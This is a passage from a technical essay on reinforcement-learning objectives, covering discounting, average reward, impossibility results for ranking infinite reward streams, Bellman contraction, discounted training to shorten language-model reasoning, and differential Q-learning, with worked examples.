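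Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion without probability. He uses a weaker form of Pareto sensitivity, which requires an improvement to raise a stream's rank only if it occurs at infinitely many dates. For any endless list of dates $n_1<n_2<n_3<\dots$, he defines two streams. The first has a reward of 1 from $n_1$ until just before $n_2$, from $n_3$ until just before $n_4$, and so on. The second has a reward of 1 from $n_2$ until just before $n_3$, from $n_4$ until just before $n_5$, and so on. All other rewards are 0.

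Deleting $n_1$ from the list swaps the two streams, except for a finite stretch at the start. Lauwers shows that deleting dates from any list for which the second stream ranks higher can produce a list for which it does not, and vice versa. The lists for which the second stream ranks higher therefore form a non-Ramsey set, and Adrian Mathias had shown that Solovay's axioms alone cannot prove that such sets exist. The name comes from a theorem in combinatorics by Frank Ramsey, who also condemned discounting.

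Weakening Pareto sensitivity further does not always help. Zame's result still applies if rewards can take any value from 0 to 1 and a ranking must prefer one stream to another only when it is better at every date. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, one explicit ranking that meets this condition puts 1, 1, 1, … first and treats all other streams as equal, but it is nearly useless for choosing between policies.

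### What each rule gives up

The familiar rules avoid the impossibility results by giving up different properties. In the table, rewards are bounded and $0 < \gamma < 1$. The average is the limit inferior of the running average, so that it exists for every stream.

| Rule | Gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Finite anonymity | 1, 0, 0, 0, … ranks above 0, 1, 0, 0, … |
| Average | Pareto sensitivity | 1, 0, 0, 0, … ties with 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
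| Overtaking | Completeness | 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … remain unranked |
| Average overtaking | Completeness | Two streams remain unranked if a lead of 1 changes hands at steps 10, 100, 1,000, … |
| A ranking of Svensson's kind | Explicit description and real values | A may rank above or below C, depending on how one fills the gaps |

Incompleteness may matter little in practice. Jonsson's result implies that the expected rewards of stationary policies in finite MDPs settle into a repeating pattern. If two streams both do this, the average difference between their running totals either converges or grows without limit in one direction, so average overtaking can rank any such pair. It is therefore complete on these streams, where it also satisfies finite anonymity and Pareto sensitivity and has an explicit formula. The unranked pairs involve streams that never settle into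 a repeating pattern, which can arise when policies depend on the full history or when there are infinitely many states.

### Which loss to accept

Ramsey would not have given up anonymity. He thought that discounting later enjoyments "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Henry Sidgwick had earlier argued that the date at which a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. On this view, an agent should leave some streams unranked rather than favour early rewards.

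In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans showed that any ranking of endless streams that meets certain conditions, among them continuity and consistency over time, must show some impatience. Ramsey had considered impatience a moral failing, but Koopmans derived it from conditions that a planner might reasonably want. Kenneth Arrow later accepted this reasoning, apparently with some reluctance. But the argument is only as convincing as its conditions, and continuity is easy to question if many tiny losses can add up to a large one.

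Ord keeps finite anonymity and Pareto sensitivity. He accepts that the ranking must then be either incomplete or arbitrary, and chooses incompleteness. This seems the better choice for an agent that has to act, because an arbitrary ranking that nobody can state cannot guide a decision.

The case for anonymity is weaker if all the rewards belong to one agent. Zame points out that the mathematics is the same, and indifference between generations becomes perfect patience. But Sidgwick and Ramsey were defending fairness between people, and an agent that moves one of its own rewards from Thursday to Monday takes nothing from anyone else. If it prefers C to D because the 3 comes sooner, that could just be a taste, like a dislike of risk.

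A defender of patience can reply that a reward is supposed to measure everything that matters about a step, so there is no reason to count its date separately. This reply assumes that timing doesn't matter in itself, which an impatient agent denies. Still, the objection shows only that impatience is permissible, not that an agent ought to be impatient, or how much. It also doesn't apply to every model with a single agent. A controller that manages a reservoir for two hundred years is one agent, but its late rewards stand for benefits to people not yet born, and discounting them raises Ramsey's objection again.

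## Geometric discounting

Geometric discounting gives a reward that is $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$ and adds up the weighted rewards:

$$V_\gamma=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\dots,\qquad 0\le\gamma<1$$

The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the stream's value lies between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the weights add up to 10, so a constant reward of 1 is worth 10 and a constant reward of 2 is worth 20. Every bounded stream has a finite value, which doesn't depend on the order in which the discounted terms are added. Unlike overtaking, geometric discounting lets an agent rank any two such streams and evaluate any lottery between them, but it violates finite anonymity.

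### The four streams again

The streams from the starting state have these values:

- A: $10+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$
- B: $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$
- C: $3+2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$
- D: $2+\gamma+2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$

| γ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 8 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 18 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 38 | 39.1 | 39.05 |

At $\gamma=0.8$, A leads C by a wide margin, and at $\gamma=0.9$, C is slightly ahead. They are equal when $2\gamma^2+6\gamma-7=0$, at $\gamma\approx0.898$. D passes A at about 0.899, and B passes A at about 0.909. C stays ahead of D by $1-\gamma$ at every discount factor because its 3 comes immediately. Discounting therefore ranks C above D, while the overtaking criterion ties them.

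The environment is the same in every row of the table, yet two agents with the same rewards choose differently at the starting state if one has $\gamma=0.89$ and the other $\gamma=0.90$. The discount factor is therefore as much a part of the goal as the rewards. If A's first reward rises from 10 to 100, the switch to C moves up to about $\gamma=0.990$. For any fixed $\gamma$, a large enough first reward makes A the best choice, whereas under overtaking even a first reward of a million left A in last place.

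### How far ahead the agent looks

The weights from step $h$ onwards add up to $\gamma^h/(1-\gamma)$, which is a fraction $\gamma^h$ of the whole. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which half the weight is gone. Setting $\gamma^h=\tfrac12$ gives

$$h=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

Hutter also defines the horizon as $1/(1-\gamma)$, the total weight divided by the weight of the present reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps until only a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight remains, which is $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma$ rounded up.

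| γ | Steps until half the weight is gone | 1/(1−γ) | Steps until 1% of the weight is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

The horizon stays the same length however long the agent has been running, and rewards beyond it still count. At $\gamma=0.95$, a reward of 1,000 that arrives in 100 steps is worth about 5.9 now, so an agent would give up an immediate reward of 5 for it.

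Hutter remarks that for every effective horizon, and so for every $\gamma<1$, some task needs a longer one. A horizon of 5, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He also points to a result about bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to learn. For any $\gamma<1$, an agent that reasons perfectly about its uncertainty can settle permanently on the worse option.

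For example, suppose one lever pays 0.6 at every step. A second lever either pays 1 at every step, with probability 0.1, or never pays, and a single pull reveals which. At $\gamma=0.9$, staying with the first lever is worth 6. Trying the second is worth 10 if it pays and $0.9\times6=5.4$ if it does not, which averages 5.86. The agent therefore never tries it, and with probability 0.1 it forgoes 0.4 per step forever. At $\gamma=0.99$, staying is worth 60 and trying the second lever is worth about 63.5 on average, so the agent tries it.

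### Why the Bellman equation has one solution

With discounting, we can solve the Bellman equation of an endless task by starting from any guess $v$, putting it into the right-hand side and taking the result as the next guess:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Suppose that two guesses $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in any state. Then:

1. For a given state and action, the expected value of the next state is a weighted average of the guessed values, with the same weights for $v$ and $w$. The two averages differ by at most $d$.
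2. Multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces the difference to at most $\gamma d$. Adding the immediate reward leaves it unchanged, since the reward is the same for both guesses.
3. If no action's score differs by more than $\gamma d$, the highest score doesn't either, even if a different action now has it.

The updated guesses therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction.

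There is at most one solution. A solution is a guess that the update leaves unchanged, so two solutions at distance $d$ would still be at distance $d$ after the update, which requires $d\le\gamma d$ and hence $d=0$. A solution also exists, because each round of updating changes the guess by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the round before. The changes therefore add up to a finite amount, and the guesses converge to a solution. Dewanto and Gallagher cite Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem for this step. The argument also works for the value of a fixed policy, which needs no maximum.

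For the state that pays 2 forever, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a first guess of 0, the guesses run 0, 2, 3.8, 5.42, … and their distances from the true value of 20 are 20, 18, 16.2, 14.58, … The error falls to 1% of its original size after 44 rounds. This takes 459 rounds at $\gamma=0.99$ and 4,603 at 0.999. These figures match the last column above because both calculations find the first $k$ for which $\gamma^k$ is below 0.01.

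The contraction also resolves the earlier case of the agent that could collect a single reward of 1 at any time. Its equation had infinitely many solutions without discounting, but with discounting it becomes $V=\max(1,\gamma V)$, which only $V=1$ solves. Waiting one step is now worth $\gamma$, which is less than the 1 from collecting at once, so the agent is no longer indifferent between the two.

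Discounting is also convenient, according to Dewanto and Gallagher, because its theory is the same whether a policy's Markov chain has one recurrent class or several, while algorithms for the average reward have to estimate or assume which is the case. They also collect results showing that the errors of many learning algorithms grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so learning generally takes more data when $\gamma$ is closer to 1.

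### What the discount factor stands for

A modeller can set $\gamma$ to 0.95 for different reasons, and the reason determines whether an agent that picks A over C is making a mistake.

One is **time preference**, which means that the agent, or the person it acts for, simply values a reward less if it comes later. The matching interest rate in economics is $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, about 5.3% per step at $\gamma=0.95$, because 0.95 invested at that rate grows to 1 in one step. On this reading $\gamma$ describes what someone wants, so an agent with $\gamma=0.8$ is right to take A.

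Another is **a chance of ending**. Suppose that after each step the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does, and pays nothing afterwards. The agent receives $r_t$ only if the process has survived $t$ such chances, which happens with probability $\gamma^t$. If $T$ is the number of rewards it receives before the end, the expected plain total of a fixed stream is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\Big]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr(T>t)\,r_t=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

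The discounted sum equals the expected unweighted sum of rewards for an agent that survives each step with probability $\gamma$. Such an agent may have no preference about timing and discount later rewards only because it may stop running before it collects them. Its lifetime averages $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the effective horizon is the point at which it has an even chance of still running. Under this interpretation, one can check $\gamma$ against observed failure rates. If a machine breaks down once in a thousand steps on average, $\gamma$ should be 0.999.

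The equivalence has limits. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a constant $\gamma$ may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the state or the action, as it does for a robot that can drive off a ledge. The equivalence also covers only expected totals. With a 10% chance of ending at each step, a stream of 2s has an expected total of 20, but one time in ten the agent gets just 2. The discounted sum leaves out this spread, which would matter to an agent that dislikes risk.

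Finally, $\gamma$ can be **a computational aid** that makes no claim about what anyone wants. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which belongs to the task, from a lower guidance discount factor, which the learning algorithm uses. They study temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that nudge the estimated value of a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lowering the discount factor from $\gamma_e$ to $\gamma$ turns out to have exactly the same effect as keeping $\gamma_e$, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding a penalty

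$$\lambda\,\hat V(s)^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9, for instance, is the same as adding a penalty with $\lambda=0.05$. The penalty pulls the estimates towards zero, much as statisticians shrink noisy estimates to avoid overfitting.

Amit and colleagues tested this by estimating values at a discount factor of 0.99 from 50-step runs in 1,000 randomly generated 4 × 4 grid worlds. With few runs, learning at a lower discount factor gave clearly better estimates of the values at 0.99. The benefit was greater when the data covered the states evenly and when the process moved slowly between regions. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters helped about as much in these small problems, so the only special advantage of discounting here is that it is easy to apply.

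The cost is that the agent optimizes for the wrong horizon. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reproduces a bound by Nan Jiang and colleagues for an agent that plans with a learned model. If the task has discount factor $\gamma$ and the agent plans with a smaller one, $\beta$, its loss is at most the sum of two costs. The cost of the shortened horizon is

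$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)$$

The cost of errors in a model learned from $n$ samples of each action in each state is

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}}$$

Here $N$ is the product of the number of states, the number of actions and the number of policies that could be optimal at $\beta$. The number of such policies grows as $\beta$ rises. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor $1/(1-\beta)^2$ from 10,000 to 100. But if the task's own discount factor is 0.99, the term for the shortened horizon rises from 0 to $90R_{\max}$, and no policy can earn more than $100R_{\max}$. The bound is too loose to guide the choice of discount factor, but in experiments intermediate values did best, and the best value rose with the amount of data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline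 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds the same trade-off for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. A lower discount factor is needed when the dataset is small or covers the relevant situations poorly.

On this last reading, an agent makes an error if it takes A because its algorithm uses $\gamma=0.8$ when the task's own factor is 0.95. A designer who sets $\gamma=0.99$ out of habit has not decided which of the three readings applies, but the agent will still act on that value.

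### When the agent cannot represent every policy

In the workshop paper *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to discounting in tasks that never end. The usual definition counts a policy as optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Two policies can therefore be incomparable, each doing better from some states. This causes no trouble when the agent can choose an action for each state separately, because some policy is then best from every state. Large problems have too many states for that, so the agent relies on function approximation, for example a neural network with many fewer parameters than there are states, and can represent only some policies. Among those, there may be no policy that is best from every state.

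Here is a minimal case. A machine alternates between states $x$ and $y$ whatever the agent does. Lever L pays 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, and lever R pays 0 in $x$ and 1 in $y$. An agent that can tell the states apart earns 1 at every step. Now suppose that its policy has to treat the two states alike. At $\gamma=0.9$ the values are:

| Policy | Starting from x | Starting from y |
|---|---|---|
| Always L | 5.26 | 4.74 |
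| Always R | 4.74 | 5.26 |

Neither policy is better from both states. Choosing between the levers at random does not help, because raising the probability of L increases the value of $x$ and lowers the value of $y$. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan had already found this conflict for agents whose sensors cannot distinguish all states, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. They also showed that confusing only two states can reduce the reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

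Naik and colleagues conclude that the phrase "best representable policy" has no meaning here, and that discounted control in continuing tasks does not maximize any objective. The obvious fix is to maximize a weighted average of the state values, $\sum_s\mu(s)V(s)$. The argument then depends on which weights $\mu$ are used. Naik and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends in it.

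### The discounted value averaged over the long run

Under this weighting the discount factor drops out. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy and spends a share $d(s)$ of its time in state $s$ in the long run. Let $g$ be the policy's gain, $\sum_s d(s)r(s)$. The discounted values satisfy

$$V(s)=r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)V(s')$$

Multiply both sides by $d(s)$ and add over all states. The left side becomes the average value, $\bar V$. The rewards on the right become $g$. In the remaining term, the factor that multiplies $V(s')$ is $\sum_s d(s)p(s'\mid s)$, the probability of being in $s'$ one step after drawing a state according to $d$. Long-run shares do not change from one step to the next, so this is $d(s')$ again, and the whole term equals $\gamma\bar V$. Hence

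$$\bar V=g+\gamma\bar V\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar V=\frac{g}{1-\gamma}$$

The policy of always pulling L is a good check, because it yields 1, 0, 1, 0, … from $x$ and 0, 1, 0, 1, … from $y$. These streams are worth $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. The agent spends half its time in each state, so the average value is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}=\frac{1/2}{1-\gamma}$$

The gain is ½, as the identity requires. At $\gamma=0.9$, the average of 5.26 and 4.74 is 5.

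Under these weights, maximizing discounted value means maximizing the average reward, whatever the discount factor. Among the four streams, B, C and D tie, and A's initial 10 has no effect because the agent spends a vanishing share of its time at the starting state.

An algorithm that maximizes discounted value does not necessarily maximize the average reward. Naik and colleagues show this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes take five steps and the 2 comes on the last of them. Right has the higher gain, 0.4 against 0.2, but an agent that compares discounted values at the point of choice goes right only if $2\gamma^4>1$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.84. The identity still holds. At $\gamma=0.5$, the average state is worth 0.8 to an agent that always goes right and 0.4 to one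 that always goes left. The average is higher for the agent that goes right because it spends most of its time close to a reward of 2. Standard algorithms don't account for this, because they compare the actions in each state without counting how a policy changes the time spent in other states.

### A fixed starting distribution

There is a simpler choice of weights, the probabilities with which the task begins in each state. The objective

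$$J(\pi)=\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,V^\pi(s)$$

is a single number for every policy, including the policies of a restricted class, so any two can be compared. Dewanto and Gallagher give it as the standard objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters step by step in whatever direction raises it. If the machine starts in $x$, always pulling L is the best policy that treats the states alike.

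Naik and colleagues reject this objective, arguing that it gives too much importance to the beginning of the agent's life and that a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again. Their title overstates this argument, because discounted control with restricted policies is an optimization problem once someone fixes a starting distribution. The disagreement is over whether it is the right problem to solve.

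Suppose R gives a reward of 1.05 in $y$ instead of 1. Always pulling R then has the higher gain, 0.525 against 0.5. But if the machine starts in $x$ and $\gamma=0.9$, R is worth 4.97 and L is worth 5.26, so the agent pulls L for ever and gives up an average of 0.025 per step to get one early reward. One step later the machine is in $y$. If the agent compared the two again from there, it would choose R, which is worth 5.53 against 4.74 for L. This reversal does not occur when the agent can represent every policy, because one policy is then best from both states.

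Whether L is a mistake depends on where $\gamma$ came from. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 because the machine has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step, the machine will last 10 steps on average, and L is the right choice. If the designer picked 0.9 only to keep the sum finite, the objection of Naik and colleagues is sound, because L gives up long-run reward in a task that never ends.

The original conflict can also arise with the average reward. If the machine is changed so that $x$ and $y$ each lead only back to themselves, always pulling L earns an average of 1 from $x$ and 0 from $y$, while always pulling R earns 0 from $x$ and 1 from $y$. Naik and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the long-run shares do not depend on the starting state. They also claim that a numerical objective guarantees an optimal representable policy. This is true for a finite set of policies, but many neural-network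 policies give every action a positive probability. If the best behaviour is to choose one action with certainty, such policies can approach it but never reach it, so none of them is optimal under the average or the discounted sum.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) still gives this objection as a reason to prefer the average in continuing tasks. Earlier work suggests that discounting and averaging may differ less in practice than in concept. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* (2002) that, with linear approximation, the discounted estimates approach those of the average-reward method as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They suspected that the reported computational advantages of the average came from poor scaling of one component of the discounted method.

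Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, keeps the average as the goal but also improves discounted algorithms by subtracting the average of the observed rewards from each reward. The identity suggests why this should help. The values of a policy average $g/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 if the gain is 2 and $\gamma=0.99$. The subtraction reduces this large constant to zero, so the learner no longer has to estimate it along with the much smaller differences between states that decide which action is best.

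### Discounting to shorten a language model's reasoning

The starting distribution is uncontroversial when a task begins afresh each time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies discounting to language models that write out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is one step, and the starting distribution is the distribution of questions. A checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a correct answer after 200 tokens is worth as much as one after 2,000, although the longer one takes more computation to produce.

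Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. If a policy answers correctly with probability $p$ and its correct answers take $L$ steps on average, then for $\gamma$ close to 1 its value is approximately

$$p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big]$$

The paper proves that, in any finite class of policies, the shortest of the most accurate policies has the highest discounted value whenever $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. How close $\gamma$ must be depends on the class. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time and always uses 200 tokens, while another is right 78% of the time and always uses 100. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted value only if $\gamma^{100}>0.975$, which means $\gamma$ must be above about 0.99975.

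The researchers trained four models with and without discounting. They did not discount the reward for correct formatting, and they added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model, since a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. They also gave the discounted runs extra attempts where needed, so that both versions were trained on similar amounts of text. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and the other tests are harder.

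| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted → discounted | Mean tokens, undiscounted → discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% → 91.07% | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% → 81.07% | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% → 64.55% | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% → 24.75% | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% → 61.00% | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% → 19.33% | 1,264 → 800 |
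| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46% → 29.85% | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% → 35.67% | 1,060 → 708 |

The fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, used 14% to 22% fewer tokens on the last four tests. Its accuracy rose by 9.5 points on AMC 2023 and changed by less than 1 point on the others.

The savings in length are large and consistent. Accuracy stayed stable partly because the researchers reported, for each model and dataset, the setting with the shortest outputs among those whose training accuracy had not fallen below that of the undiscounted run. The accuracy gains also deserve some caution, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and Phi-4's improvement there means fewer than two more problems solved per attempt at the test.

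With a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, Ayoub and colleagues varied the discount factor. Lower values reliably shortened the answers but could also make them less accurate. Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the checking program required or dropped zeros from the end of long numbers.

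## Average reward

An agent that maximizes the average reward needs no discount factor. It judges a policy by its gain, the reward per step that the policy earns in the long run:

$$g(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

Dewanto and Gallagher note that the gain is finite for every stationary policy in a finite MDP. If the policy's Markov chain has a single recurrent class, the gain is the same from every starting state and equals $\sum_s d(s)r(s)$, where $d(s)$ is again the long-run share of time in state $s$. For example, one policy for the can-collecting robot is to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. A quarter of its searches leave the battery low, and one recharge restores it, so the robot spends on average four steps with a high battery for every step with a low one. Its gain is (4 × 2 + 1 × 0)/5 = 1.6. A robot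 that always waits has a gain of 1.

### Gain and bias

Gain leaves out everything that fades with time, such as the initial 10 in stream A. The bias measures what gain leaves out. It is the total by which the rewards exceed or fall short of the gain:

$$b(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(r_t-g)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

| Stream | Gain | Reward minus gain | Bias | Total of the first n rewards, n ≥ 2 |
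|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9, 0, 0, 0, … | 9 | n + 9 |
| B | 2 | −2, 0, 0, 0, … | −2 | 2n − 2 |
| C | 2 | 1, −2, 0, 0, … | −1 | 2n − 1 |
| D | 2 | 0, −1, 0, 0, … | −1 | 2n − 1 |

The last column repeats the running totals from the overtaking comparison. Plotted against $n$, each is a straight line with the gain as its slope and the bias as its intercept. B, C and D tie for the highest gain, and A has the lowest. A's bias of 9 doesn't improve its rank, because it is measured relative to a gain of 1, while the other three biases are measured relative to a gain of 2.

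If the rewards cycle forever, the sum in the definition of bias does not converge. For 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the gain is ½ and the running sum of reward minus gain alternates between ½ and 0. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, define the bias as the long-run average of these running sums, which here is ¼. When the sum does converge, both definitions give the same number.

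### Equations for gain and bias

Let $W_T(s)$ be the expected total of the first $T$ rewards from state $s$, under a policy with a single gain $g$. For large $T$, $W_T(s)\approx Tg+b(s)$. Splitting off the first reward gives

$$W_T(s)=r(s)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,W_{T-1}(s')$$

Substituting the approximation on both sides turns this into $Tg+b(s)=r(s)+(T-1)g+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)b(s')$. Cancelling $(T-1)g$ leaves the evaluation equation:

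$$g+b(s)=r(s)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,b(s')$$

For the robot, there are two equations:

- high battery: $g+b(\text{high})=2+\tfrac34b(\text{high})+\tfrac14b(\text{low})$
- low battery: $g+b(\text{low})=0+b(\text{high})$

The low-battery equation gives $b(\text{high})-b(\text{low})=g$. The high-battery equation then becomes $g=2-\tfrac14g$, so $g=1.6$. The robot therefore earns 1.6 less reward in total if it starts with a low battery instead of a high one.

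These two equations have three unknowns, so they cannot determine all three. Adding the same constant $c$ to every bias raises both sides of each equation by $c$, because the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. The equations therefore fix only the differences between biases. With discounting, the right side would rise by only $\gamma c$, so the shifted values would no longer solve the equation.

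The equations do determine the gain uniquely. Weighting them by $d(s)$, as with the discounted values, cancels the bias terms and leaves $g=\sum_s d(s)r(s)$. The constant missing from the bias doesn't affect decisions, which depend only on how much better one state is than another. Adding the condition $\sum_s d(s)b(s)=0$ gives the actual bias, because an agent that starts from the long-run distribution earns $g$ on average at every step. The result is $b(\text{high})=0.32$ and $b(\text{low})=-1.28$.

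The optimality equation replaces the policy's action with the best one:

$$g+b(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s')\Big]$$

On a low battery, recharging scores 0 + 0.32 and waiting scores 1 − 1.28 = −0.28, so recharging is better even though its immediate reward is lower. Searching on a low battery would beat recharging only if it drained the battery less than about 12% of the time, assuming the rescuers return the robot fully charged.

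A solution of this equation identifies an optimal policy, and the proof is short. The maximum is at least as large as the score of any action, so whatever the agent does at step $t$, its expected reward is at most $g+b(s_t)-\mathbb{E}[b(s_{t+1})]$. Adding these bounds over $T$ steps cancels all the intermediate biases:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\Big]\le Tg+b(s_0)-\mathbb{E}[b(s_T)]$$

The biases have a finite range, so their contribution to the average goes to zero as $T$ grows. No policy, even one that depends on the full history, can therefore average more than $g$. If the agent always takes a maximizing action, the inequality becomes an equality and the average is exactly $g$.

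### When mistakes are irreversible

The optimality equation above has a single $g$, so it assumes that the best achievable gain is the same from every state, as it is in a communicating MDP. A policy can still have different gains from different states. If two connected rooms give rewards of 1 and 2 per step, an agent that never moves has a gain of 1 or 2 depending on where it starts, but the best gain is 2 from both rooms.

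The four-stream example is different, because an agent that picks A can never get back. The best gain is 2 at the starting state and 1 at the state that pays 1 forever. Each state then needs its own gain and a second equation:

$$g(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')$$

The agent keeps only the actions that achieve this maximum, then applies the earlier equation to them. This removes A at the starting state. With a bias of 0 at the state that gives a reward of 2 forever, the remaining scores are 0 for B, 3 − 2 = 1 for C and 2 − 1 = 1 for D. An agent that solves both equations therefore rejects B, even though B has the highest possible gain. Further criteria exist for breaking ties in gain.

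Irreversibility is worse for an agent that has to learn. Suppose one of two unmarked doors leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, the other leads to 2 per step forever, and neither allows a return. The agent can only guess, and it can't switch after finding out which door was better, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a gain of 2. Wan and colleagues therefore assume a communicating MDP. They add that an environment with completely disconnected parts would not be a problem for a learner, which would optimize within the part where it started. That case differs from the two doors because the agent never had a choice between the parts.

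A simulator removes the difficulty during training, because the learner can sample from any state and undo any mistake, but the difficulty remains when the learner has only a fixed dataset. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) presents the first algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset when some policies have different gains from different states. It proves that the data must cover what the target policy does from every state, including states it soon leaves for good.

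### Differential Q-learning, line by line

Wan and colleagues introduced differential Q-learning, which learns the gain and the relative values from experience. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state, and one further number, $\bar R$, which estimates the best achievable gain. The agent can start with all of them at 0. At each step it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$ and makes three calculations:

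$$\delta=r-\bar R+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$
$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$
$$\bar R\leftarrow\bar R+\eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

The first line computes the temporal-difference error $\delta$, which is the new evidence about the action's value minus the old estimate. This evidence is the reward minus the estimated gain, plus the value of the best action in the next state. The second line moves the old estimate part of the way towards this evidence, with step size $\alpha$. The third line moves the estimated gain in the same direction, with the step scaled by a positive constant $\eta$.

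Suppose that $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$, and that the robot starts with a high battery:

| Step | Reward | Next battery state | δ | Updated Q | Updated R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, high battery | 2 | high | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Search, high battery | 2 | low | 1.7 | 0.37 | 0.185 |
| Recharge, low battery | 0 | high | 0.185 | 0.0185 | 0.194 |

Recharging gets a positive value although it gives no reward itself, because it leads to a state from which the robot has learned to expect reward. Meanwhile $\bar R$ rises. When $\bar R$ is too low, the errors are positive on average and raise it, and when it is too high, they are negative on average and lower it.

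The maximum in the first line lets $\bar R$ approach the best gain while the agent continues to explore. A simple average of the observed rewards would describe the agent's exploratory behaviour instead of the best policy, because an agent that is still learning has to try inferior actions.

Each step changes $\bar R$ by $\eta$ times the change in one table entry, so after any number of steps, $\bar R$ has changed by $\eta$ times the change in the sum of all the entries. In the example, the entries add up to 0.3885, and half of that is 0.194. The optimality equation determines the differences between the values, and this relation determines the free constant, because the sum of the values has to match the final $\bar R$.

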